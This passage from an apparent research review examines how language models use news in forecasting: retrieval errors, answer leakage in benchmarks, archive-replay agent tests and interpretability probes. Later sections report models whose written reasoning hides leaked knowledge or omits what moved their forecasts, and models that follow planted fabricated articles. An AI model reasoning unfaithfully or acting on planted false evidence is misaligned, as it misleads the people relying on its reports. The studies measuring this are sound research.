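| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

News did not improve accuracy overall. The differences between domains are rough estimates because each domain had 25 questions. The study's Brier scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures. GPT-4.1's reported Brier score on geopolitics is 0.40 with 88% of its answers correct, but the worst possible score at that accuracy is 0.34. This is probably because the scoring sometimes treated confidence in the answer "no" as the probability of "yes". GPT-5's Brier scores don't conflict with its accuracy in this way, and they improved with news in five of the six domains.

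Karkar and Chopra group the errors caused by news into three types. One is *recency bias*, which means giving fresh headlines too much weight relative to longer experience. In their example, a model put the chance that the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June at 34%, then raised it to 54% after reading about record highs. The index fell short. This is not conclusive evidence of bias, because an event with a 54% chance often fails to happen, and an index close to its record may well have justified a higher forecast.

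In *rumour overweighting*, or rumour anchoring, a model treats speculation as fact. One model was 85% confident that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that described such a rise as "likely", it became 65% confident that tariffs would exceed 150%, even though no government had adopted the policy.

*Definition drift* is the clearest mistake of the three because it is a mistake whatever the outcome. One question was whether applications to MATS, a research training programme, would open in March. Most of the search results were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered about the trucking show instead.

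Similar errors persist in much newer models. In tests by Wang and colleagues, retrieval changed the average forecast from poor to good on 41 questions and from good to poor on 11. Several models trusted a specific but unofficial report of a launch date over a newer official statement. Others applied one coin's production timeline to a different coin. When published forecasts all overestimated a film's opening weekend, searches returned those forecasts and the models followed them.

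News can also make small models overestimate the probability of events. In Lu and Zhang's ordinary runs, it raised one model's average forecast from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events occurred. The model's discrimination improved slightly, but its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250.

Current models probably fall short more because they lack information than because they misread it. Tao and colleagues used a model with access to the outcomes to examine cases where forecasts did much worse than the market. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public facts missing from the evidence as to facts the forecasters had misread. Some forecasters did plainly misread the evidence. For example, three of the four models gave a 43% to 60% chance that more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week, even though the canal's limits allowed at most 226. The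 market gave a 6% chance.

### How the answer leaks into the test

Most of these experiments use questions that have already resolved, because waiting for new outcomes takes months. Information from after the forecast date can then reach the model in several ways, which affect the measured benefit of news differently.

Withheld information can reach a model through its training. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish cutoff dates as guidance for users, not as a guarantee that a model knows nothing later. They told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it gave the correct date of a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi that November. It may have guessed the date, because newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore what it learned later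 does not solve the problem, because models cannot reliably judge the dates of what they know.

A model that learned the outcome in training will look too accurate both with and without the news, and it will look unresponsive because the news adds nothing to what it learned. EvolveCast could have this problem, because its questions opened after October 2023 and its models date from mid-2024 to early 2025, with undisclosed exact cutoffs. Comparing a model with itself would not cancel the effect here, since a model that had learned the outcome would change its forecast very little. Yuan and colleagues argue that such comparisons largely do cancel it. The safest remedy is to use only questions that opened after the model's release, as Tao and colleagues did.

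Search tools create the opposite bias, because later information in the results improves only the forecasts made with news. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for material on 393 resolved questions, using Google's date filter to exclude anything published after each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page still gave away the answer, and on DuckDuckGo the figure was 55%. Some pages had changed since their listed date. A 2016 article about North Korean missiles was unchanged, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. An omission can also reveal the outcome, as when a timeline of US–Iranian conflict up to 2025 mentions no war.

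These leaks can account for all of the apparent benefit of news. On 93 questions, the model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information and 0.108 with pages that leaked heavily (lower is better). Tao and colleagues found the same effect when they reran their searches after the questions had settled. With date-filtered results from the search service Exa, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080, far better than the market's 0.176 on live information.

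Checking the content of each page helps but does not remove every leak. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 search results still contained later facts after filtering. If these leaks were spread evenly, a model that read 20 results would have about a one in four chance of seeing at least one. Search rankings can leak too. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. The gains Wang and colleagues found are more credible, because about four fifths of the improvement appeared with the archive alone, which holds only pages captured before the forecast date.

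Sometimes the question itself reveals the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 collects resolved questions, including one from 2021 that asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had resolved by 2025, the answer must be "no". Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 10% of the questions in PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark, are trivial for similar reasons. Questions written from news reports have a related flaw, since hardly anyone would ask whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit unless one had. Such clues are present with and without news, so they inflate accuracy in both conditions and leave less room for the news to improve it.

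The choice of questions can also make news look more helpful than it is. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) found that posts from the discussion site Reddit improved the Brier scores of eight out of nine models, but it included only markets for which earlier posts strongly supported the winning side. This excludes cases where public discussion pointed the wrong way, so the result probably overstates how much the posts would help on an ordinary set of questions.

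The last problem is that retrieved pages may contain other people's forecasts. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), searching improved a model's Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085. Showing it the market price without search improved the score to 0.103, about 42% of that gain. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that every model that was shown the price, from a small untrained one to Claude Opus 4.5, converged on the crowd's forecast. Traders move the price when news arrives, so a model that copies the price will appear to follow the news closely. The experiment will then overstate how well the model interprets evidence. Tao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues therefore hide market prices from their models, although an article that quotes bookmakers' odds can reveal much the same information.

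## Replaying the past from a frozen archive of news

Adding an article to a prompt tests a single update. Someone who follows a question for months also has to notice which new stories matter, look up the details and decide whether an old forecast still holds. Researchers can test all of this with *pastcasting*, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened, using only material from before those events. The model works through an archive of dated news, and researchers can replay the same months with another model or with some of the news removed.

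*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays the first three months of 2026. A date-limited web search had leaked the medallists of an Olympic ski race, so the researchers gave the models a fixed archive of 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources, stored as dated copies that later edits cannot change.

### A simulated day

The simulation starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 open questions and 7.12 million articles. Over the next 88 days it adds 244,000 articles, and the questions resolve between 1 January and 28 March. A language model wrote the questions from Al Jazeera reports, and about half of them concern war or international politics. The questions don't list possible answers, so for "Who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister?", the agent has to think of the candidates itself. It can give probabilities to up to five.

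On each simulated day, the agent opens a file that lists the questions and its latest forecasts. It searches the archive, which returns only articles dated up to that day, and reads the ones it chooses. It can then revise any of its forecasts before ending the day. The program then releases the next day's articles, along with the answers to any questions that have resolved and the agent's score on each, so the agent can learn from its mistakes.

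Agents do not have to revisit a question. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models made forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the remaining days, until the team added prompts that encouraged them to update. GPT 5.5, the most accurate of the five agents in the main test, took about 3,700 steps in a single run.

FutureSim measures forecasts with a skill score, for which higher is better:

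skill score = 1 − sum of (probability − result)²

The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared differences between each answer's probability and its result, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other. In a sample forecast from Goel and colleagues, GPT 5.5 gave Balendra Shah a 34% chance of becoming Nepal's prime minister and gave four other people 18%, 12%, 8% and 5%. Shah became prime minister, so the forecast scores 1 − (0.66² + 0.18² + 0.12² + 0.08² + 0.05²), or 0.51. Complete confidence in the right answer scores 1, making no forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores −1. A forecast can include the right answer and still score below 0. For example, an agent that gave the eventual Super Bowl winner 15%, and three losing teams 55%, 20% and 10%, would score −0.075.

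A negative average is a sign of miscalibration, and usually of overconfidence. If a candidate's true chance is 20% and the agent names no other candidate, assigning 20% gives an expected score of 0.04, while assigning 50% gives −0.05. An agent with almost no information could score at or slightly above zero by assigning suitably low probabilities. Of the five agents, only GPT 5.5 started above zero, and the three based on open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) finished below it in their standard set-ups.

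### How much of the news the agent used

Goel and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 under three conditions and compared its accuracy, meaning the share of questions on which its most probable answer was correct:

| What GPT 5.5 could use | Accuracy | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| No articles after the first day | 17.9% | Fell below zero |
| New articles every day | 24.8% | Stayed above zero |
| Each question asked afresh, one day before it resolved | 31.2% | About the same as with daily articles |

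The percentages are low partly because the questions are hard. The four best agents all failed on 229 of the 330. Accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points between the first condition and the last, and daily updating accounted for 6.9 of those points, about half of the available gain. This estimate is rough because each half amounts to only 20 or so questions.

In the first condition, the agent kept revising its forecasts even though no new articles arrived. Each forecast grew more confident as a result, which pushed the agent's skill score below zero. Research by He and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that reason at length about one question.

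The gap between the second and third conditions is harder to interpret because they differ in two ways. An agent that starts fresh on a question has no earlier forecast to anchor it. It also spends a whole session on that question, whereas an agent in the simulation divides its attention among as many as 330. The simulation agent's lower accuracy could come from sticking to old forecasts or from neglecting some questions.

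Forecast-Dojo, the replay by Ye and colleagues, helps separate these explanations. Every question gets its own session at each date, and in one version the agent also receives the notes it wrote at the previous date. GPT-5.5 picked the right outcome 57.7% of the time with or without its notes. Its Brier score was 0.571 with them and 0.564 without them. (These scores add up the errors over every possible outcome, so they run higher than scores for yes-or-no questions.) If old forecasts held the model back badly, the notes should have worsened its score more. Divided attention therefore probably explains most of the shortfall in FutureSim, though the two tests use different questions and tools.

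Accuracy and the skill score also lead to different conclusions. When GPT 5.5 answered each question from scratch, it ranked the right answer first more often but assigned probabilities poorly, so its skill score did not improve significantly. Daily updating accounted for about half of the gain in accuracy but nearly all of the gain in the quality of the probabilities.

News in the archive also helps little if the agent searches poorly. In a further test, the team replaced GPT 5.5's own research with a single search for the question's title, again one day before the question resolved. Accuracy fell from 31.2% to about half that, no better than with no new articles.

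In Forecast-Dojo, agents without notes improved less than the market over the same months. Their average Brier score fell from 0.670 early in an event to 0.606 near its end, about 40% of the market's improvement from 0.597 to 0.438. Some of the difference may come from information that traders had and the archive lacked.

Some of FutureSim's questions also had a market on Polymarket, and the FutureSim team compared GPT 5.5's changing forecasts with the market price. On Nepal's next prime minister, the model moved with the market but slightly behind it. It was ahead of the market on the Super Bowl and Portugal's runoff election, and much worse on the Grammy awards and a British constituency election. These examples show that the model's updates can be sensible, but they are too few to show how often.

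Agents also update their forecasts while they research a single question. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks this process in two trained agents. One agent's average Brier score on 229 questions improved from 0.200 at its first recorded forecast to 0.160 at its last. Its average score changed little over the final quarter of the research.

### Recovering from a bad start

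Agents that start with different forecasts have different amounts of room to improve, so their updating is hard to compare. Goel and colleagues therefore ran a version in which every agent started with the same poor forecasts, which Qwen3.6 Plus had made on the first day. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts. GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen3.6 Plus barely improved at all.

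None of these agents reached zero, the score an agent would get by making no forecasts. They could see their negative scores as questions resolved, and they had access to three months of news. The team concludes that agents stay anchored to bad initial forecasts.

An agent could fail this test even if it weighed every new article correctly, because evidence that raises a sound forecast from 20% to 60% raises a mistaken one from 2% to only 11%. To recover fully, the agent has to discard the old forecast and make a new one from everything it can find. A good forecaster needs this skill as well as the separate skill of updating.

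The team's prompts for the experiment may also have discouraged such a fresh start, because they included the rule "Do NOT re-predict questions from scratch unless you find specific new evidence." An agent that obeyed this rule would keep many of the bad forecasts. Repeating the experiment without the rule would show how much of the anchoring comes from the models.

The agents did better on the questions they revisited. Accuracy and skill scores both rose quickly on the 46 questions where every agent revised its forecast at least once. Goel and colleagues suggest that these questions probably had the strongest new evidence, so the agents might have gained less by revising the others.

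Agents can also anchor on other forecasters' numbers. The team ran three copies of an older model, DeepSeek V3.2, together and showed each copy the group's average forecast. The scoring rewarded a copy for doing better than the others, so it had reason to depart from the average when it had better information. Even so, the copies' forecasts moved towards the average, while those of copies running alone drifted apart.

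### Memory and harness

A *harness* is the set of prompts, tools and memory that makes a model work as an agent. FutureSim's agents run too long to keep everything they read in context, so the harness lets them save notes in files. When the team removed this ability, all three models it tested did worse. Without notes, an agent had to reason about a question from scratch, and if its searches found only weak evidence, it sometimes moved too far towards a plausible but unsupported answer. Agents with notes more often kept a reasonable earlier forecast.

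Goel and colleagues also found cases, across models, in which an agent treated explanations and lessons from its own earlier notes as established fact and then made overconfident mistakes. For example, a guess that an agent writes down in January can look like evidence when it rereads the note in March. The researchers did not count these cases, so the effect on the scores is unknown.

Notes were less helpful in Forecast-Dojo than in FutureSim, improving the Brier score of six models and worsening that of the other six. But they reduced the cost of research by 8% to 33% for the five proprietary models. The difference from FutureSim makes sense if notes help mainly by saving work. An agent with one question can repeat its research at each date, which is impractical for an agent with hundreds.

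The rest of the harness also affects scores. FutureSim includes an improved version that tells agents how much working memory they have left, keeps separate notes for each question and makes them update those notes before the day ends. With it, the scores of all the open-weight models rose above zero. In its standard harness, Qwen3.6 Plus had become worse over the three months as it grew more confident in its existing forecasts.

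No single harness suits every model. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) compares the company's own research harness with model developers' toolkits. GPT-5.5 scored 0.009 better with its developer's toolkit, at about four times the cost, while Claude Opus 4.8's score did not change significantly at the same level of effort.

### How accurate people update

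Studies of human forecasters suggest which updating habits to look for. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts from a four-year tournament. They measured separately how often people updated, how far they moved each time and how often they confirmed an existing forecast. Accurate forecasters tended to make small, frequent changes. People more inclined to change their forecasts than to confirm them also improved more over time. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) also lists frequent updating among the main predictors of accuracy.

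Small updates may be a sign of accuracy more than a cause of it. A person who reads the news every day learns of a big development in stages and so makes several small updates where an occasional reader makes one large one. Someone whose first forecast was good also has less to correct. An experiment described in a Scientific American article offers some evidence of cause and effect. Researchers gave a random half of the participants an hour of training in forecasting, and those people then made smaller, more frequent updates and were more accurate than the others. But the training could have improved their accuracy in other ways, with the smaller updates as a by-product.

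The FutureSim agents fit the human pattern only loosely. GPT 5.5 took the most actions and did best. GLM 5.1 made the fewest updates and did poorly, even though it was seldom overconfident. When its chosen answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50% in only 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.4% for GPT 5.5. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the two took similar numbers of actions.

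The evidence an agent finds seems to matter more than how much research it does. Ye and colleagues counted how much newly dated evidence each model recorded in its notes, relative to the other models. This count had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the model's improvement during an event, compared with 0.49 for the number of articles opened and 0.31 for the number of searches. These figures are imprecise because they cover only 12 models, but they suggest why update frequency alone is a poor guide to improvement. GPT 5.5 kept updating when FutureSim gave it no new articles, and its forecasts got worse.

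### Separating research from judgment

A bad forecast can mean that an agent never found the crucial article, or that it read the article and misjudged it. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) separate these failures with Bench to the Future 2, which has 1,417 questions originally asked in October 2025 and a frozen collection of 15 million web documents. Each agent uses the collection to research a question and forecasts it once.

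The team tested four models in two ways. In one, each model did its own research. In the other, all four read the same ready-made research summaries and could not search, so differences between them should come mainly from judgment. These are their Brier scores:

| Model | Own research | Supplied research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
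| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best forecaster when each model did its own research, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was better when both had the same material. Opus's lead seems to have come from finding better information. The comparison doesn't fully separate research from reasoning, because a summary can suit one model's way of reasoning better than another's. All four models were less well calibrated with the supplied research, and the paper does not explain why.

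Grok 4.20, a cautious forecaster, was the best calibrated of the four models when it did its own research. It was also the least accurate, because its discrimination was only about half that of Opus.

Expert human forecasters then read Opus 4.6's reasoning on 130 questions where it had done badly, either in absolute terms or compared with a more accurate system the team had built. They found serious reasoning errors in 24. In some, the agent had relied on a base rate even though something had disrupted the process that produced it. In others, it had worked out a very good forecast and then replaced it with a more conservative prior. The reviewers looked only at poor forecasts, so the review did not measure how often good forecasts rest on bad reasoning.

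Both kinds of failure occurred on the question of whether Brazil's lower house would pass a bill on recycling and reuse by the end of 2025. The house had repeatedly scheduled the bill without voting on it, and Opus gave it a 30% chance. But Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, which gave the government a strong reason to pass the bill, and the house approved it 12 days before the summit opened. In its first run, the agent failed at research, making 17 searches about the bill and none about the summit. In a second run, it found information about COP30 but misjudged its importance and still gave only 35%. The team's more accurate system identified the summit as important and gave 70%.

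Opus made nearly the opposite mistake about a Nigerian university strike, where it was too easily swayed by a recent statement instead of leaning too heavily on the past. The union's president had said that the next stage of its action would be "total", and Opus gave a new strike a 72% chance. It had read his statement that the union would meet before deciding, but left this condition out of its final reasoning. It also gave little weight to reports that negotiations were progressing. The more accurate system gave 30%, and no new strike took place.

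### What newer models change

A frozen archive eventually becomes unsuitable for testing new models because their training data extend past the forecast dates. Claude Opus 4.7, whose knowledge cutoff is January 2026, appeared to use knowledge of later events when Liptay and colleagues ran it on questions from October 2025.

FutureSim has the same problem. The team has since run Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model released in June 2026, but considers it contaminated, meaning its training data may have included some of the answers. News would add little to the forecasts of a model already trained on the outcomes, so this run cannot show whether Fable 5 failed to update. The team also tried GLM-5.2 and found it no better than GLM-5.1.

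Newer questions allow a fairer comparison. FutureSearch, where Liptay and colleagues work, has released Bench to the Future 3, with questions asked in April and May 2026. On a version with about 1,900 questions, the scores of Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were only 0.0005 apart. On the current leaderboard of 2,386 questions, Claude Opus 5 scores 0.120, against 0.132 for Opus 4.8 and 0.135 for GPT-6 Astra, which ran at a low reasoning setting (FutureSearch, 2026). The leaderboard doesn't include GPT-5.5, which led FutureSim, or Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model in Bench to the Future 2 when each model did its own research. But GPT-5.6 Sol had better Brier scores than either of them in Forecast-Dojo, and Claude Opus 5 beat Sol by 0.017 on the leaderboard. The older rankings therefore probably no longer show what the best systems can do.

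Opus 5's lead may come partly from its prior. Its training data run to May 2026, so FutureSearch checked whether they contained the outcomes. The model could not name the winners of that month's Kentucky Derby or Eurovision Song Contest, and its advantage was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff. FutureSearch found no leaked answers, but notes that a model with more recent knowledge of the world can search more effectively.

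Agents answer each question in Bench to the Future 3 only once, so its scores do not measure whether newer models have become better at revising an old forecast. Forecast-Dojo provides some evidence on two of these models. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well with and without its earlier notes on the questions where it gave a usable answer in both conditions. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly worse with its notes, scoring 0.605 compared with 0.589 without them (lower is better).

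## When the forecast is settled inside the model

The tests described so far compare a model's input with its forecast. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can also examine the numbers it computes in between, to check whether the written reasoning matches what moved the forecast and to find the point at which the forecast stopped changing.

In July 2026, a team of interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, did this with Eternis-Forecaster, a model trained specifically for forecasting, with versions of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The questions came from OpenForesight, a collection that Chandak, Goel and colleagues generated from news reports for *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025). One question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Most prompts include up to five passages from news articles,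 all published at least a month before the question resolved. The model reasons in writing, then gives one answer and the probability that it is correct. On the 302 test questions, the smaller version was right about 37% of the time but gave an average probability of about 50%.

That probability is the model's confidence in its own answer, whatever the answer is. Most studies in earlier sections asked models for the probability of a fixed event, and this difference affects how to read several results below.

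### Reading confidence from activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from them. To train theirs, the team had the model answer past questions, recorded the activations at one layer and labelled each answer right or wrong. They then adjusted the probe, leaving the model itself unchanged, to make this penalty as small as possible on average:

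penalty = −log(p) if the answer was right, or −log(1 − p) if it was wrong

Here p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is right. If answers with a given pattern of activations are correct 40% of the time, the average penalty is lowest when the probe gives 40%, so training pushes the probe towards calibrated estimates. The team tried all 36 layers and several points in the reasoning, and chose a probe that reads layer 21 near the end.

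They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence using *expected calibration error*. This is the average gap, across ten bins of estimates, between the mean estimate in a bin and the share of its answers that were right. The error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with about 75% were right only 44% of the time.

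A right answer had about a 0.76 chance of getting a higher estimate than a wrong one, whether the estimate came from the probe or from the model's stated confidence. The probe's better calibration therefore does not show that the model had better knowledge inside than it put into words. The probe had also learned from many outcomes how often the model was wrong, while the stated confidence had received no such correction. A simple rule that turned 93% into 70% and 75% into 44% might have closed much of the gap. In a side test on mathematics problems, the team did correct stated confidence in this way, and for one of two models it was then slightly better calibrated than the probe.

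The results for GLM-4.5-Air, a larger general-purpose model, are better evidence of hidden information. Calibration error was 0.102 for the probe and 0.255 for stated confidence. The probe also had better discrimination (0.78 against 0.69), which a simple correction to the stated confidence could not have produced. The probe's advantage remained when the team excluded runs in which the model had already written a probability during its reasoning. On the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe greatly improved calibration, but its advantage in discrimination was no longer statistically clear after a similar check.

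Probes on the 8-billion-parameter forecaster discriminated about as well when they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found a similar early signal in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters answering trivia questions. This signal may reflect little more than how hard the question is. A probe also shows only that the activations contain information, which the model may not use.

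### Removing one article at a time

People who want to know what a forecast is based on usually read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. If that reasoning is faithful, removing an article that influenced the forecast should change the reasoning too. The team tested this on 354 questions by removing one article at a time, which gave 1,303 pairs of prompts that differed by a single article. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the stated probabilities. In 460 pairs the two averages differed by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those (23%) the written reasoning did not change.

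"Did not change" means that the reasoning with and without the article differed no more than the three original runs differed from each other. The team measured this by comparing shared words and character sequences. This measure could miss a short edit that reverses an argument, or count a paraphrase as a change.

The 0.05 threshold is also low for averages of three runs. Noise alone gives the difference between two such averages a standard deviation of 0.82σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. As a rough guide, identical runs of Lu and Zhang's small model differed by 0.06 on average, which implies a σ of about 0.053 if the errors follow a bell curve. With that much noise, a quarter of all pairs would cross the threshold even if no article had any influence. That would be about 325 pairs, compared with the 460 the team counted.

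Some other models are steadier, and some are much more erratic. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports that repeated forecasts of whether a cancer trial would be completed typically had a standard deviation of about 0.02 for models such as Claude and GPT-5.5. That much noise would push almost no pairs over the threshold. But in the same study, a DeepSeek model's forecasts jumped between 0% and 100% on about a fifth of the trials it forecast repeatedly.

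Noise would also make the reasoning look less faithful than it is. When a probability moves by chance, nothing makes the reasoning change beyond its own random variation, so up to half of these false alarms could count as "unchanged". If half did, 214 false alarms would be enough to produce all 107 suspicious pairs. To measure the false-alarm rate directly, one could run each original prompt six times and count how often the first three runs differ from the last three by more than 0.05. With 20 runs of each prompt, noise like that of Lu and Zhang's model would cross the threshold in well under 1% of pairs.

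The test can also miss large effects, because the probability is the model's confidence in whichever answer it gives. Suppose the model names Yulia Svyrydenko as Ukraine's next prime minister with 60% confidence when it has a certain article, and the incumbent with 60% confidence when it does not. The article completely changes the forecast, but the stated probability stays the same. If three runs give three different names, their average confidence is not a forecast of any one outcome.

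The team then used a probe to check the 107 suspicious pairs. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in about 79% of them, and in 84% of all the removal and insertion cases. Calling the probe a lie detector, as the team does, overstates the result, because leaving out an influence is not the same as lying. The agreement also doesn't rule out noise, since if the probe read the same sampled runs, random variation in the reasoning could have moved both numbers together.

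Reasoning can also cite evidence that had little influence. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) had two larger models forecast whether clinical trials would be completed and quote the passages of the trial plan that supported each forecast. Deleting the quoted passages changed DeepSeek V4 Flash's forecasts 1.4 times as much as deleting random passages of the same length, and GPT-5.6 Terra's 1.2 times as much. On 37% of the trials, DeepSeek gave exactly the same probability without the evidence it had cited. Other passages may have contained the same information, and a model that favours round or extreme numbers will often give the same one twice. Even so, the quoted passages were a poor guide to what the forecasts depended on.

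Written reasoning can hide leaked knowledge too. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), models told to ignore everything after a certain date wrote reasoning that stayed within that limit, but their forecasts still reflected later knowledge. The effect was largest in models trained to reason at length, even though their reasoning showed the fewest signs of it.

### Following a fabricated article

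Next, the team added false evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions, and a judge model checked how the forecaster responded to it in its reasoning. On 81.2% of the questions, the forecaster followed the fabricated article and cited it openly. On 14.7% it discussed the article but resisted it, and on only 2.5% did it follow the article without mentioning it. These figures slightly overstate how often the forecaster cited the article openly, because a mention in any one of three runs was enough to count.

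The model's forecasts responded to the articles here, and its reasoning disclosed their influence, but the model barely distinguished good articles from poor ones. The team concluded that it treated any plausible article as strong evidence, with a high likelihood ratio, regardless of quality.

Showing a model one convincing forgery per question is a weak test of whether it can tell good evidence from bad, because even a careful reader might believe the forgery. A better test would present the same claim from sources of differing reliability, or alongside genuine articles that contradict it, and compare how far the forecast moves each time.

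Shen's results suggest that stronger models may be more selective about which evidence they follow. Shen gave DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Terra short statements about how features of each trial had related to the outcomes of past trials, which made their forecasts more accurate. Shen then reversed every statement, so that a feature associated with early termination appeared to favour completion. DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 8.1 points below its level without any statements. GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy was about the same with the reversed statements (63.7%) as without any (62.9%).

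### Answering without reasoning

To find out when the forecast is settled, the team used *forced answers*. A reasoning model normally writes its chain of thought in a marked block and then answers. The researchers filled in an empty block, so the 32-billion-parameter forecaster had to answer immediately. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning, on three sets of questions:

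| Questions | Articles in the prompt | Forced answer matched the usual one | Rank correlation of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight test set | Yes | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | Yes | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | Few or none | 56% | 0.78 |

On two thirds of the questions in one test set, the model gave the same answer, with nearly the same confidence, whether or not it had reasoned first. Reasoning improved accuracy across that whole set by only 1.9 percentage points, and by less on the other two sets. When the model was wrong after being forced to answer without reasoning, it corrected itself after reasoning in 4% of cases and gave the same wrong answer in 72%.

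The 67% may understate how much was settled in advance, because the model's answers vary from run to run. Across repeated runs of the 8-billion-parameter version with normal reasoning, the share giving the most common answer ranged from 66% at the least random setting to 30% at the most random. Some of the mismatches between forced and usual answers are therefore probably due to chance rather than reasoning.

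A forced answer also gives probabilities for several candidate answers, and reasoning mostly raised the probability of the candidate that was already ahead. The model was more accurate after reasoning when its initial probabilities were more concentrated. It was right on 56% of questions in the most concentrated third, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the least concentrated third. Skipping the reasoning on questions that looked settled cut generated text by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

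### Before the reasoning, but after the articles

The test shows that the forecast was largely settled before the reasoning began, but not whether it was settled before the model read the articles. A model processes the whole prompt before it produces its first word, and on most of these questions the prompt included the articles, so the forced answer could already reflect that evidence rather than a prior.

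The articles probably did improve the forecasts. When the supplied passages mentioned the correct answer, the 8-billion-parameter forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 26% to 33% when they did not. Part of this gap must come from the questions, since a favourite for a post or a planned venue is both easier to guess and more likely to appear in the news. Chandak and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They gave several other models similar questions with and without news passages, and the passages improved accuracy by 9% to 18%. If Eternis-Forecaster benefits similarly, it gains far more from reading the articles than from reasoning about them.

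The missing comparison is a forced answer without the articles. Researchers would force the model to answer from the question alone, which gives its prior, then force another answer after adding the articles, and finally let it reason. Suppose Svyrydenko's probability is 5% from the question alone, 65% with the articles and 75% after reasoning. In log-odds, the forecast moved 3.56 during reading and only 0.48 during reasoning, so it was settled early but followed the evidence closely. If her probability had been 65% from the start, the articles would have added nothing and the forecast would have been a prior.

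This comparison would also avoid the problem with stated confidence, because it tracks the probability of one named answer throughout. It would need a placebo, such as articles on another subject, and questions whose relevant articles contain news the model did not learn in training.

The removal test included a prompt with no articles for every question, so the team already had much of what it needed to compare forecasts with and without articles. The Al Jazeera questions from early 2026 come close to supplying the half without articles. Their prompts contained few or no articles, and the forced answer still matched the usual one 56% of the time, so a forecast can settle early from a prior alone. But these are different questions from the ones with articles, so they can't show how many answers the articles would have changed.

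### Larger models

Tests on larger models have mostly used questions with known answers. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the one behind the forecasting study, applied probes and forced answers to DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. On a general-knowledge test that mainly requires recall, probes could often recover the final answer from the activations almost as soon as the reasoning began. On graduate-level science questions, early readings were close to chance and improved gradually as the models reasoned. The paper also compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained to imitate it and found that larger models tended to settle on answers to easy questions earlier.

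Whether a model settles on its answer early thus seems to depend on how hard the question is for that model. A forecasting question might resemble recall if the model only has to pick the favourite, or a hard science problem if it has to combine several pieces of evidence. The OpenForesight results look more like recall, but they come from a fairly small model that read short passages.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in a model's activations that predicted whether it would use an external tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. They also pushed the activations along or against this pattern, which reversed the model's decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision. This is evidence that an early internal signal can cause a decision as well as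 predict it, but none of these studies changed activations to test whether the same is true of forecasts.

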